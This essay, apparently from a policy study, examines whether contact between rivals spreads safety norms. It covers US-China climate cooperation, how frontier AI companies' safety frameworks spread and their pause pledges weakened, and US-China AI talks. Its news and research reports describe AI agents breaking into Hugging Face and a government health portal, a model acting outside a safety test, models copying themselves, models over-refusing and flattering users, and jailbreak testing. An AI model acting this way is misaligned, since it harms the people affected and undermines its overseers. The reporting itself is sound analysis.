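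In 1998 the government moved responsibility for climate policy from the meteorological administration to the economic planning commission. It then relied less on scientists who could explain the warming and more on economists and energy specialists, because they could estimate what a target would cost.

Agreement on the science did not lead quickly to lower emissions. China's carbon dioxide emissions nearly tripled between 2000 and 2013, while its scientists were helping to lead the IPCC's work. Emissions might have risen even faster without the scientists' influence, but for most of that period the government clearly put economic growth first.

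### The Clean Energy Research Center

Presidents Obama and Hu announced the US-China Clean Energy Research Center in November 2009. The two countries contributed equally to its five-year budget of $150 million, which came from public and private sources. Each country's money paid for its own researchers. Universities, laboratories and companies formed three groups, working on cleaner coal, cleaner vehicles and energy-efficient buildings.

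American companies worried about losing their inventions, so the two governments agreed on detailed intellectual property rules in 2011. Participants kept the rights to anything they had invented before the project and owned what they invented alone during it. Partners who invented something together had to agree on how to share and license it in each country.

Joanna Lewis of Georgetown University found that the centre's rules helped build trust but that jointly owned inventions were rare. Companies probably kept their most valuable technology out of the shared projects, which limited both leakage and what the partners could achieve together.

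The centre was too small to explain much of China's move to clean energy. Its budget averaged $30 million a year for both countries, while China invested more than $80 billion in renewable energy in 2014. China had also passed its renewable energy law in 2005, four years before Obama and Hu announced the centre. Its main contribution was probably to give researchers and officials practice in working together. In 2014 the two governments extended it for another five years.

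### The 2014 announcement and its domestic causes

In November 2014 Obama and Xi announced their climate targets together in Beijing. The United States would cut its emissions 26 to 28 percent below the 2005 level by 2025. China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030, and about 20 percent of its energy would come from non-fossil sources by then. China had never before named a date for a peak, and the announcement helped prepare for the Paris Agreement a year later.

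The Chinese target of "around 2030" may not have required much extra effort, because it fit both projections that researchers at MIT and Tsinghua University had published shortly before the announcement. Using a model they had built together, they projected that emissions would level off between 2030 and 2040 if China continued its existing efforts, or between 2025 and 2035 with stronger policies.

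China also had strong domestic reasons to burn less coal. In January 2013 severe smog covered Beijing and much of northern China, and that September the government ordered heavily polluted regions to limit coal use. The premier, Li Keqiang, declared a "war" on pollution in March 2014, eight months before the joint announcement. Energy security was another reason to use less fossil fuel, since China was becoming the world's largest net importer of oil. Its planners also saw solar panels, batteries and electric cars as industries in which China could lead.

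These motives would probably have led China to adopt most of the same policies without American diplomacy. The talks may have affected when and how publicly China made its promise. Xi could present the target as a deal between equals, and each president could tell domestic critics that the other country was acting too.

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), used in refrigerators and air conditioners, provide a better test because they warm the climate but don't cause smog. China had resisted limits on them for years. In June 2013 Xi and Obama agreed to work together to reduce them, and in 2016 China joined a worldwide agreement to do so. Contact seems to have mattered more here, although richer countries also promised to help pay.

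### When a rival's gain serves the shared aim

Chinese solar companies learned a great deal from foreigners. Shi Zhengrong, who founded the manufacturer Suntech in 2001, had trained at a leading solar laboratory in Australia, and Chinese factories bought much of their early equipment from Western suppliers. Theft may also have helped. The American prosecutors who indicted Chinese hackers in 2014 over Westinghouse's reactor designs also accused them of stealing from SolarWorld, a solar manufacturer.

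This knowledge, together with large subsidies and enormous factories, made China the dominant producer. Solar panel prices fell by roughly 90 percent during the 2010s, and by the early 2020s China had more than 80 percent of the world's capacity at every main stage of production. SolarWorld's German parent filed for insolvency in 2017.

Western companies lost most of the market through the transfer, but the climate benefited because a solar panel avoids the same emissions whoever makes it. People who cared mainly about warming could therefore welcome the transfer of capability, while people who cared mainly about jobs regretted it. Governments that worry about depending on a rival for energy equipment have another reason to regret it.

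Cleaner coal technology is a harder case. A more efficient power station emits less carbon dioxide for each unit of electricity, but it also makes coal cheaper to use, so a country may burn coal for longer.

A rival's gain from a technology serves the shared aim when wider use of the technology reduces the common danger and the rival can't easily use it to do harm. Vaccines against pandemic diseases and cooling systems for civilian reactors usually meet both conditions, but a high-containment laboratory like the one in Wuhan may not.

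In AI, accident reporting probably meets both conditions too. Reinforcement learning from human feedback may not, because the rival could use it to build more powerful systems that add to the danger the exchange was meant to reduce. That could do much more harm than losing market share.

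## How safety frameworks spread among competing Western AI companies

Safety norms can spread between AI companies in the United States and Britain about as easily as between any rivals. Their researchers share a language, attend the same conferences and often change employers, and the companies are subject to similar laws. If engagement achieves little among these companies, there is less reason to expect it to achieve much between the United States and China.

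The norm that has spread furthest among competing Western AI companies is that a developer should publish a safety framework, stating which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

### From one framework to five

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy tied safeguards to a model's abilities, so a model able to help someone make a biological weapon would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. If Anthropic couldn't provide that protection in time, it would pause training. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

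Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had hoped its policy would start a "race to the top", in which other companies would introduce similar policies and governments might turn them into law. Publishing the policy was therefore a light form of engagement. OpenAI published a similar policy three months after Anthropic did, and Google DeepMind published one eight months after Anthropic.

| Company | First framework | What it shared with Anthropic's | What it changed or left out |
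|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Danger thresholds, and limits on releasing or developing a model that crosses them | Used a scorecard with four risk levels, and added persuasion as a risk |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Danger thresholds and regular tests | Described possible safeguards but made few firm promises to use them |
| Meta | February 2025 | Danger thresholds, and a promise to stop development at the highest one | Left out the risk of AI acting on its own |
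| xAI | Draft in February 2025, final version in August 2025 | Danger thresholds | Defined several thresholds as scores on public tests |

The later companies kept the general structure of the earlier frameworks but were often vaguer about what would happen when a model crossed a threshold. xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had substantially implemented its framework, but the Institute found in July 2026 that xAI had no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about release. This looks like decoupling, in which an organization adopts a formal policy without fully putting it into practice.

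### Why the others followed

Some details suggest borrowing between the companies. Anthropic promised to retest a model whenever its "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better training methods, grew fourfold. OpenAI set its threshold at a twofold increase and Google DeepMind at a sixfold increase. The three companies are unlikely to have arrived at the same kind of schedule separately.

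The companies may instead have taken the idea of safety frameworks from a common source, a go-between that several of them trusted. Anthropic credited the idea to ARC Evals (now METR), a small nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities and whose founder had worked at OpenAI. ARC Evals published its own guide a week after Anthropic released its policy.

OpenAI was also already moving toward a safety framework. In late October 2023, five weeks after Anthropic's announcement, it said that it was writing its own policy and had formed a team to assess catastrophic risks. The British government had asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before a summit at Bletchley Park that November. Anthropic's example may have influenced the content of OpenAI's policy more than the decision to write one.

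Staff moving between companies probably helped safety frameworks spread. Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI, so people at the two companies already knew each other's arguments about risk. But hiring people who know a norm doesn't give them the authority to apply it. xAI also recruited some of its founding team from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it still took seventeen months to produce even a draft framework.

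Summits best explain when companies published their safety frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Zhipu of China, promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in France. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit opened. Meta published its framework a week before the French summit in February 2025, more than sixteen months after Anthropic's. Amazon, Microsoft and xAI published theirs that same month.

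The effects of engagement and government pressure are hard to separate here, because companies at a summit make commitments to each other and to the host government at the same time. The pressure was also fairly weak. The French company Mistral signed the Seoul commitments, but two years later the Future of Life Institute was still urging it to publish a full framework.

Law came later and mostly affected revisions to the frameworks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes harmful manipulation and loss of control among the risks developers should address. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework that September. Meta, which refused to sign the code, has since added provisions on loss of control, a risk that California's SB 53 also covers. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and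 xAI all published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

These laws draw partly on company frameworks, which *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Oxford research centre GovAI, calls a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. Anthropic's example may therefore have reached reluctant competitors through legislation. That would be a success for the race to the top, but only part of the norm would have spread. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework and follow it, but largely lets the developer choose its own thresholds. A company that expects a fine for breaking its commitments also has a reason to commit to less.

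### Sharing warnings and testing each other's models

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 as a place to compare safety methods. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new abilities in AI models. Like the reactor operators' association, it keeps most of this information private, so outsiders can't tell whether one member's warning has changed another's safeguards. Comparing members with non-members, such as xAI when it wrote its framework, is also unreliable because companies that choose to join may already differ from those that don't.

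The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2025 is much better documented. Each company ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and both relaxed some external safeguards so that the tests could work. OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting "jailbreaks", which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. On questions designed to tempt a model into making things up, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time. This avoided many false statements but made the models less useful, and they were still often wrong when they did answer.

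In Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models, o3 was the most robust. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs or biological weapons, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). The Claude models were more cautious but flattered users, at times confirming their delusions.

There is little sign that the results changed either company's plans. OpenAI pointed to improvements in GPT-5, including less flattery and more resistance to misuse. But it had released GPT-5 in early August, about three weeks before the companies published their findings, and it said Anthropic's criticisms generally matched its existing research priorities. Anthropic may have shared some results before the launch, but OpenAI doesn't attribute any particular change in the model to those results.

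The exercise taught OpenAI about testing. Some of the Claude models' apparent failures were actually errors by the software that graded the answers, and OpenAI said the work had led it to re-examine some of its own evaluations. Anthropic's tests also included scenarios that were unfamiliar to OpenAI, such as ones in which a model might report wrongdoing. This supports premise 2, that contact changes what people know how to do, but not premise 3, that they then make sacrifices to behave more carefully.

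Commercial rivalry interfered even with these modest tests. Shortly afterward, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to its models in a dispute over terms of use, Techzine reports.

In 2026 the two companies tried to formalize mutual testing. Their lawyers discussed a binding agreement, as The Information first reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Each company would have had access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of that report. Ehsan (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the deal reached the contract stage before the companies dropped it for unknown reasons. The agreement would not have let either company stop the other from releasing a dangerous model,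 because testing would have begun only after release.

The companies tried again that autumn. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The three now plan to launch a joint standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

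Competition law is an obstacle that scientists at a Cold War conference never faced. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that companies would need an antitrust waiver to coordinate the pace of development, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that he wouldn't wait for one. Four consumers have since sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that they agreed to slow AI down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint is built from the companies' own public statements. Two senators have proposed an exemption that would protect much of the engagement described here by letting AI companies share information about loss of control and about cyber and biological threats.

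The two companies' most recent joint act was a statement on cryptography, which Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. They said that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both have restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks, and moving their own systems to safer cryptography by mid-2027.

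This is adoption in practice, since a laboratory that hides a major discovery gives up scientific credit. But the companies may have acted alike because the same US officials advised them, rather than because of contact with each other. Each company reported its findings to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when.

### The retreat from promises to pause

While companies were adding detail to their frameworks, several were weakening the promise to stop. In February 2025 Google DeepMind revised its framework to say that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In April OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it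 didn't add much to the overall risk.

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy says of the stricter industry-wide measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." An appendix replaces the old pledge to pause with three promises that depend on competitors.

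| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead in highly capable models | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
| Every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

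None of these promises requires a delay if a careless competitor is level with Anthropic. The promise about better safeguards commits Anthropic to learning from its rivals only when doing so costs no more than it cost them. The July revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still included the appendix.

Anthropic's main reason is that a careful company that stops alone may make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic also gives practical reasons. Its tests could no longer show that a model's biological risks were low, but they couldn't show that the risks were high either, so it was hard to persuade others to act. Governments had been slow to regulate. Some safeguards in the old policy might also be impossible for one company to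 achieve, such as protecting a model from theft by the most capable intelligence services.

Critics replied that a pledge was never worth much if a company drops it when it becomes inconvenient. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and asks, "If Anthropic can’t make the commitment, why should anyone else?" The Future of Life Institute found that Meta had also weakened its pledge, and quotes reviewers who said the changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

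Anthropic's argument about careless rivals is reasonable, and a pause by one company could well achieve little. But the company also writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It gave up the pledge before having to act on it, so nobody can say whether it would have followed the original norm. Downs and colleagues' warning about treaties applies here, because companies made these promises when the thresholds seemed far away and revised them as their models came closer.

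OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 is the main evidence on the other side. OpenAI paused some training of its most advanced models after its agents attacked Hugging Face and early signs suggested that its new model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It also introduced monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20 percent, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had crossed the threshold and would need stronger safeguards.

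OpenAI complied with its framework despite the disadvantage to itself, and it didn't wait for its competitors. The framework seems to have mattered, because its threshold gave managers an agreed point at which to act. However, the pause followed an embarrassing accident, and there is no record that a rival's advice contributed to it. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, the group behind the framework, in July, but the company denies this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

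### How a weaker pledge spreads

Companies seem to copy exceptions much as they copy promises. When OpenAI wrote its clause about careless competitors, Anthropic's policy already had a similar one in a footnote. Under that footnote, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without proper ones, and would then publicly acknowledge the level of risk. OpenAI also promises a public acknowledgement in its clause. The similarity suggests copying, but two companies facing the same competitors, with lawyers worried about the same problem, could have written such clauses independently.

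Competition does more to weaken pledges than it did to spread them. Publishing a framework took little effort and could improve a company's reputation whatever its rivals did, but pausing puts a company at a greater disadvantage each time a rival refuses to pause. The exceptions also mean that one company's carelessness can spread to others. OpenAI's framework, for example, explicitly allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without them.

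Summits and laws have had less to do with the retreat. No government asked the companies to drop their pledges, and the Seoul promise not to develop a model with unacceptable risks remains formally in place. SB 53 makes it hard for a large developer to abandon its framework but doesn't require a promise to pause. This may be why the frameworks have grown longer while their promises to pause have become weaker.

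By September 2026, company leaders Amodei, Altman and Musk had all publicly called for slower AI development, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the danger to humanity. Their proposals depend on other companies slowing down too, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026). Altman said that OpenAI had begun writing a safety case before each major training run and hoped that competitors would do the same, according to 李, in *Altman再呼吁共建行业安全标准*. In November, OpenAI proposed shared thresholds that no developer would pass without showing that its safeguards worked. It described its own pause as costly and argued that a company that holds back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

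Conditional promises make engagement more valuable, because a company can't act on them without knowing what its rivals are doing. In a hypothetical example, a company will pause only if it is at least 75 percent sure that all three of its competitors will pause too. If it thinks each has an independent 80 percent chance of pausing, the chance that all three will is about 51 percent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), so it doesn't pause. If inspections raised its confidence in each competitor to 95 percent, the chance that all three will pause would be about 86 percent, and it would pause too.

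The mutual tests that OpenAI and Anthropic discussed in 2026 would have given each company little confidence that the other was keeping its promises, because they excluded unreleased models. To rely on each other's promises, the companies would need to see one another's training plans and strongest internal systems, which are what they most want to keep secret.

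## Dialogues and joint science between the United States and China on AI

Contact between the United States and China on AI mostly takes place through talks between officials, unofficial meetings of experts, and jointly published research. No American and Chinese developers are known to have tested each other's models by agreement, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025.

### The official talks

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the other side, with help from four other agencies. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected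 to American limits on chips. Each government published its own summary of the meeting.

In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The United States had already made it official policy in 2022, so the pledge was new mainly for China. The two leaders adopted the norm in words, but neither country gave up anything it was known to want, and neither can inspect the other's nuclear command system.

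The official talks on AI risk then stopped for about two years. Julian Gewirtz, the National Security Council's senior director for China under Biden, says in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that senior members of the new Trump administration openly mocked AI safety and did not want a dialogue.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry then announced that the two presidents had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. The White House published no matching statement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists, while the Chinese announcement gave no details of what they would cover, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

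On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country warn the other about AI incidents that threaten national security. China's commerce ministry said that week that the countries had held their first AI dialogue (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). After Xi's state visit to Washington a few days later, the two governments published almost the same three sentences, saying they would exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, meet next in November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two versions side by side. The most obvious difference is that the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

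The September text is the most solid result of the 2026 talks, but it is short. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the text doesn't make clear which incidents would justify using the channel. In mid-November, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

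Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would go much further than the Lima pledge, which covers only nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's account doesn't mention this agreement, and Voice of America reported in November that it appeared in no written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

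| Meeting | What both governments published | What only one side reported |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | That talks took place | Each side's complaints about the other |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | |
| Beijing, May 2026 | | China: agreement to start a dialogue. Bessent: its aim is to keep models from non-state actors |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | Bessent: alerts would cover threats to national security |
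| Shenzhen, November 2026 | | Xi: coordinate on AI safety risks. Bessent: humans involved in all military decisions that use AI |

### Experts without authority, officials without expertise

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* blames the collapse of the Geneva talks mainly on who ran them. Diplomats and White House staff held the meeting, and no agency able to test advanced models was responsible for continuing the talks, so nobody was left to do so when the American administration changed. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that some Americans had a similar complaint about the Chinese delegation. They said it consisted largely of diplomats and general policy officials who did not seriously discuss the risks of the most advanced models.

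Asia Society argues that both countries still have this problem. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main group of model testers, can't block a release, and developers work with it voluntarily. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director after four days. Bessent leads the talks because they grew out of trade negotiations. He has the president's trust, but his small Treasury staff has little background in AI. In China, many agencies have some responsibility for AI, but none is clearly in charge of judging the risks of advanced models.

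This weakens premise 1, that contact reaches people who shape the rival's conduct. Talks between leaders reach people with authority, but Gewirtz expects the leaders to agree only that AI matters and leave the details to others. Sheehan, the Carnegie fellow, told ChinaTalk that he had very low expectations of a grand bargain or a hotline and would put the effort into technical talks about testing. He thinks Chinese laboratories do little voluntary testing for extreme risks partly because they already put so much effort into complying with regulations.

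Lim and Kok (2026) note in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the companies are also missing from the official talks. That could make the incident channel much less useful, since a government can't pass on a warning it hasn't received. For example, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal in June 2026, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to a November report in Information Age.

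### The International Dialogues on AI Safety and other unofficial meetings

Scientists and policy experts kept meeting while their governments were not talking. The best-known series of meetings on extreme risks is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Its founders include Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. Participants sign a statement at the end of each one.

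| Meeting | What the participants called for |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Registration of the most powerful models, and at least a third of AI research budgets for safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five "red lines" that no AI system should cross |
| Venice, September 2024 | Agreements between countries on preparing for AI emergencies, and research on verifying safety claims |
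| Shanghai, July 2025 | Evidence from developers that a system is safe before they deploy it, and red lines that outsiders can check |

Under the Beijing red lines, no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers about any of these abilities. The list is unusually specific for a document with prominent Chinese and Western signatures. However, it sets limits for AI systems and leaves open what a developer should do when a model gets close to a line, so by Finnemore's definition it is closer to a principle than a norm.

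Chinese researchers soon tested for one of the red lines, self-copying. In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that open-weight models from Meta and Alibaba had copied themselves in 50 and 90 percent of trials, respectively. The researchers called self-copying one of the few widely recognised red lines, and said they had followed the testing methods of OpenAI and Google. This is fairly good evidence that Chinese scientists learned how to run a test from published American work. It is weaker evidence that IDAIS had an influence, because Western researchers had been testing for self-copying before the Beijing meeting. The team worked at a university, so the study doesn't show that any developer changed its conduct.

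In January 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had sent people to two confidential meetings in Geneva in 2023 with experts from Tsinghua University and other Chinese state-backed institutions. The participants published no agreement, so outsiders can't judge whether the meetings changed what anyone did.

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have discussed military uses of AI since 2019. These discussions could have helped prepare the Lima pledge, but the overlap in subject is weak evidence that they did.

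Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy whose writer has attended several Track 2 meetings, reports that the Chinese and American participants mean different things by "AI safety". The Chinese participants talk mostly about chip restrictions, the registration of models, illegal content and copyright. They ask why the United States should lead the conversation when it has no federal AI law. The Americans talk about catastrophes and loss of control, and point to California's SB 53 and consumer protection law. Some have suggested that both countries build an off-switch into their most advanced systems.

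The same author says these meetings gradually give each side a clearer sense of the other's concerns. This is believable and supports part of premise 2. But the two groups still had different priorities in 2026, after several years of meetings.

### Research that both countries sign

The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, is the largest joint scientific work on the subject. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and 30 countries, including China and the United States, named advisers for the first full edition in January 2025. It summarises evidence about what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work. Governments can comment on drafts, but unlike IPCC summaries, the text doesn't need their line-by-line approval. This makes it harder for them to weaken the findings, though it also makes it easier for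 them to ignore the report.

TIME reported in February 2026 that the United States had declined to back the second edition, while China was among its supporters. Most critics of engagement with China would not have predicted an American withdrawal.

In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of China's oldest foreign policy think tanks, published an essay on relations with the United States. It cited the *International AI Safety Report* as evidence that AI abilities were advancing quickly and that managing the risks had become a global problem. The citation is a clear sign that the report reached Chinese policy experts and affected what they write, but it does not show whether officials made a different decision because of it.

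The Singapore Consensus, published in May 2025, lists priorities for AI safety research. More than 100 people from 11 countries worked on it at a conference in Singapore, including researchers from the leading American laboratories, Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They divided safety research into assessing risks, building systems that behave as intended, and controlling systems after release. It also identifies areas where competitors would gain from working together, much as rival aircraft makers share safety information. But it does not commit anyone to fund the research, and a laboratory that later works on one of its topics may have already planned to do so.

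Joint papers are a better measure of day-to-day cooperation. WIRED counted them at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. In 2025, 141 of 5,290 papers (2.7 percent) had authors at both American and Chinese institutions, compared with 134 of 4,497 (3.0 percent) in 2024. Stanford's *AI Index* for 2023 found that the number of joint AI papers had roughly quadrupled since 2010 but rose only 2.1 percent between 2020 and 2021, the slowest growth in that period.

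These figures cover all AI research, and good counts of joint safety papers are hard to find. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated that about 40 percent of AI safety papers from 2017 to 2022 had American authors and about 12 percent had Chinese authors. Papers with authors from both countries therefore made up at most about 12 percent of the field, and probably far less.

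Personal ties seem to sustain much of this cooperation. In a 2024 study of more than 350,000 AI scientists, AlShebli and colleagues found that those who moved between the two countries often kept working with people in the country they had left. A visa rule could therefore reduce joint research even if neither government meant to restrict safety work. The study also found that joint papers are more influential. That finding is as relevant to critics of engagement as to supporters, because the papers include research that makes AI more capable.

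### What the Entity List does to contact with the Beijing Academy of AI

The Beijing Academy of AI, a nonprofit laboratory, hosted the IDAIS meeting that produced the red lines. Its annual conference has been one of the main places where Chinese and Western researchers discuss extreme risks, and Sam Altman spoke there by video in 2023. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department put the academy on its Entity List, citing concerns about China's military modernisation. The academy protested and asked the department to withdraw the decision.

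The Entity List is an export control. Sending a listed organisation goods, software or technology covered by American export rules requires a licence, which the government often refuses. The rules don't forbid conversation, and they exempt information that is published or that researchers intend to publish freely. An American scientist can still discuss a public paper at the academy's conference, and the academy's staff can download a public safety test.

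An American laboratory would probably need a licence, however, to give the academy unpublished material, such as a private set of test questions or the code that runs them. Explaining an unpublished method in detail could also count as exporting technology. The list therefore interferes most with practical help, the kind of contact that best passes on tacit knowledge.

Institutions may also avoid contact that is legal. After the Commerce Department listed the Chinese company Huawei in May 2019, the engineering association IEEE barred Huawei's employees from reviewing papers for its journals. It reversed the decision within days, after the department clarified the rules. A university lawyer who isn't sure whether a workshop needs a licence can advise staff not to go, and a cancelled visit leaves little public record. IDAIS held its next Chinese meeting in Shanghai with other hosts, but its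 meetings had already moved between cities, so the listing may not have been the reason.

### Did dialogue or Mythos bring the talks back?

In April 2026 Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and quickly write working attacks that exploited them. The company gave access only to a small group of partners because most of the flaws had not yet been fixed. On 24 April an American Treasury official said that AI would be on the agenda when Trump met Xi. Three weeks later the two presidents agreed to start a dialogue.

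The timing is strong evidence that Mythos mattered. Unofficial meetings had continued throughout 2025 without persuading the Trump administration to talk. Gewirtz links the change in Washington directly to Mythos, which convinced officials that dangerous abilities already existed. Bessent also mentioned the model on CNBC when he announced the talks.

Mythos explains less about China's approach to the talks. Sheehan heard conflicting reports, in which some Chinese officials seemed shaken by the model and others treated it as one more cyber problem. In May he thought the Americans were pushing for the talks. But several Chinese experts had asked for them before Mythos appeared. At Davos in January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving official dialogue. In February, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who had signed the IDAIS red lines, urged cooperation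 on catastrophic risks.

Gewirtz also describes an earlier change in Beijing's position. When the Biden administration first proposed putting AI safety on the leaders' agenda, Chinese officials gave it "the cold shoulder". They were unhappy about export controls and saw the proposal as part of the competition. They later agreed because other countries expected the two powers to lead and talking seemed to have little downside.

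Gewirtz helped run this policy and has a reason to think it worked, but he doesn't claim that the Americans convinced anyone about the danger. He says they may have worn the Chinese down or won them over. His account is more consistent with the Chinese wanting international standing than with evidence having persuaded them. It is reasonable to credit years of contact with making the subject normal in Beijing, but it is less clear that contact changed what Chinese leaders believed about AI.

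Better relations in general probably helped too. Trump and Xi had several meetings planned for 2026, and officials who were already negotiating tariffs could add AI to the agenda.

Dialogue may have influenced the content of the governments' agreement more than its timing. On 12 May Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's security centre proposed technical exchanges on evaluating AI safety and a way to communicate about incidents. The September agreement included an incident channel. In November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). American experts had made similar proposals in the unofficial meetings.

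But a hotline is an obvious idea, because Washington and Moscow have had one since 1963, and events during the summer made it more attractive. After the OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July, researchers also found Moonshot's Kimi K3 acting outside the limits of a safety test, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*. Both governments now had a domestic example of the problem. Most likely, Mythos and these incidents made officials want to talk, while earlier dialogue had given them proposals and counterparts who understood the subject.

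### Intelligence, chips and the charge of empty talk

Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese experts suspect joint testing would let Americans collect intelligence about Chinese AI companies. A thorough test may require access to a model's parameters, code and training data, which these experts consider unacceptable. Testing only a model's answers would be safer for the company, but verifying a promise that way may be hard.

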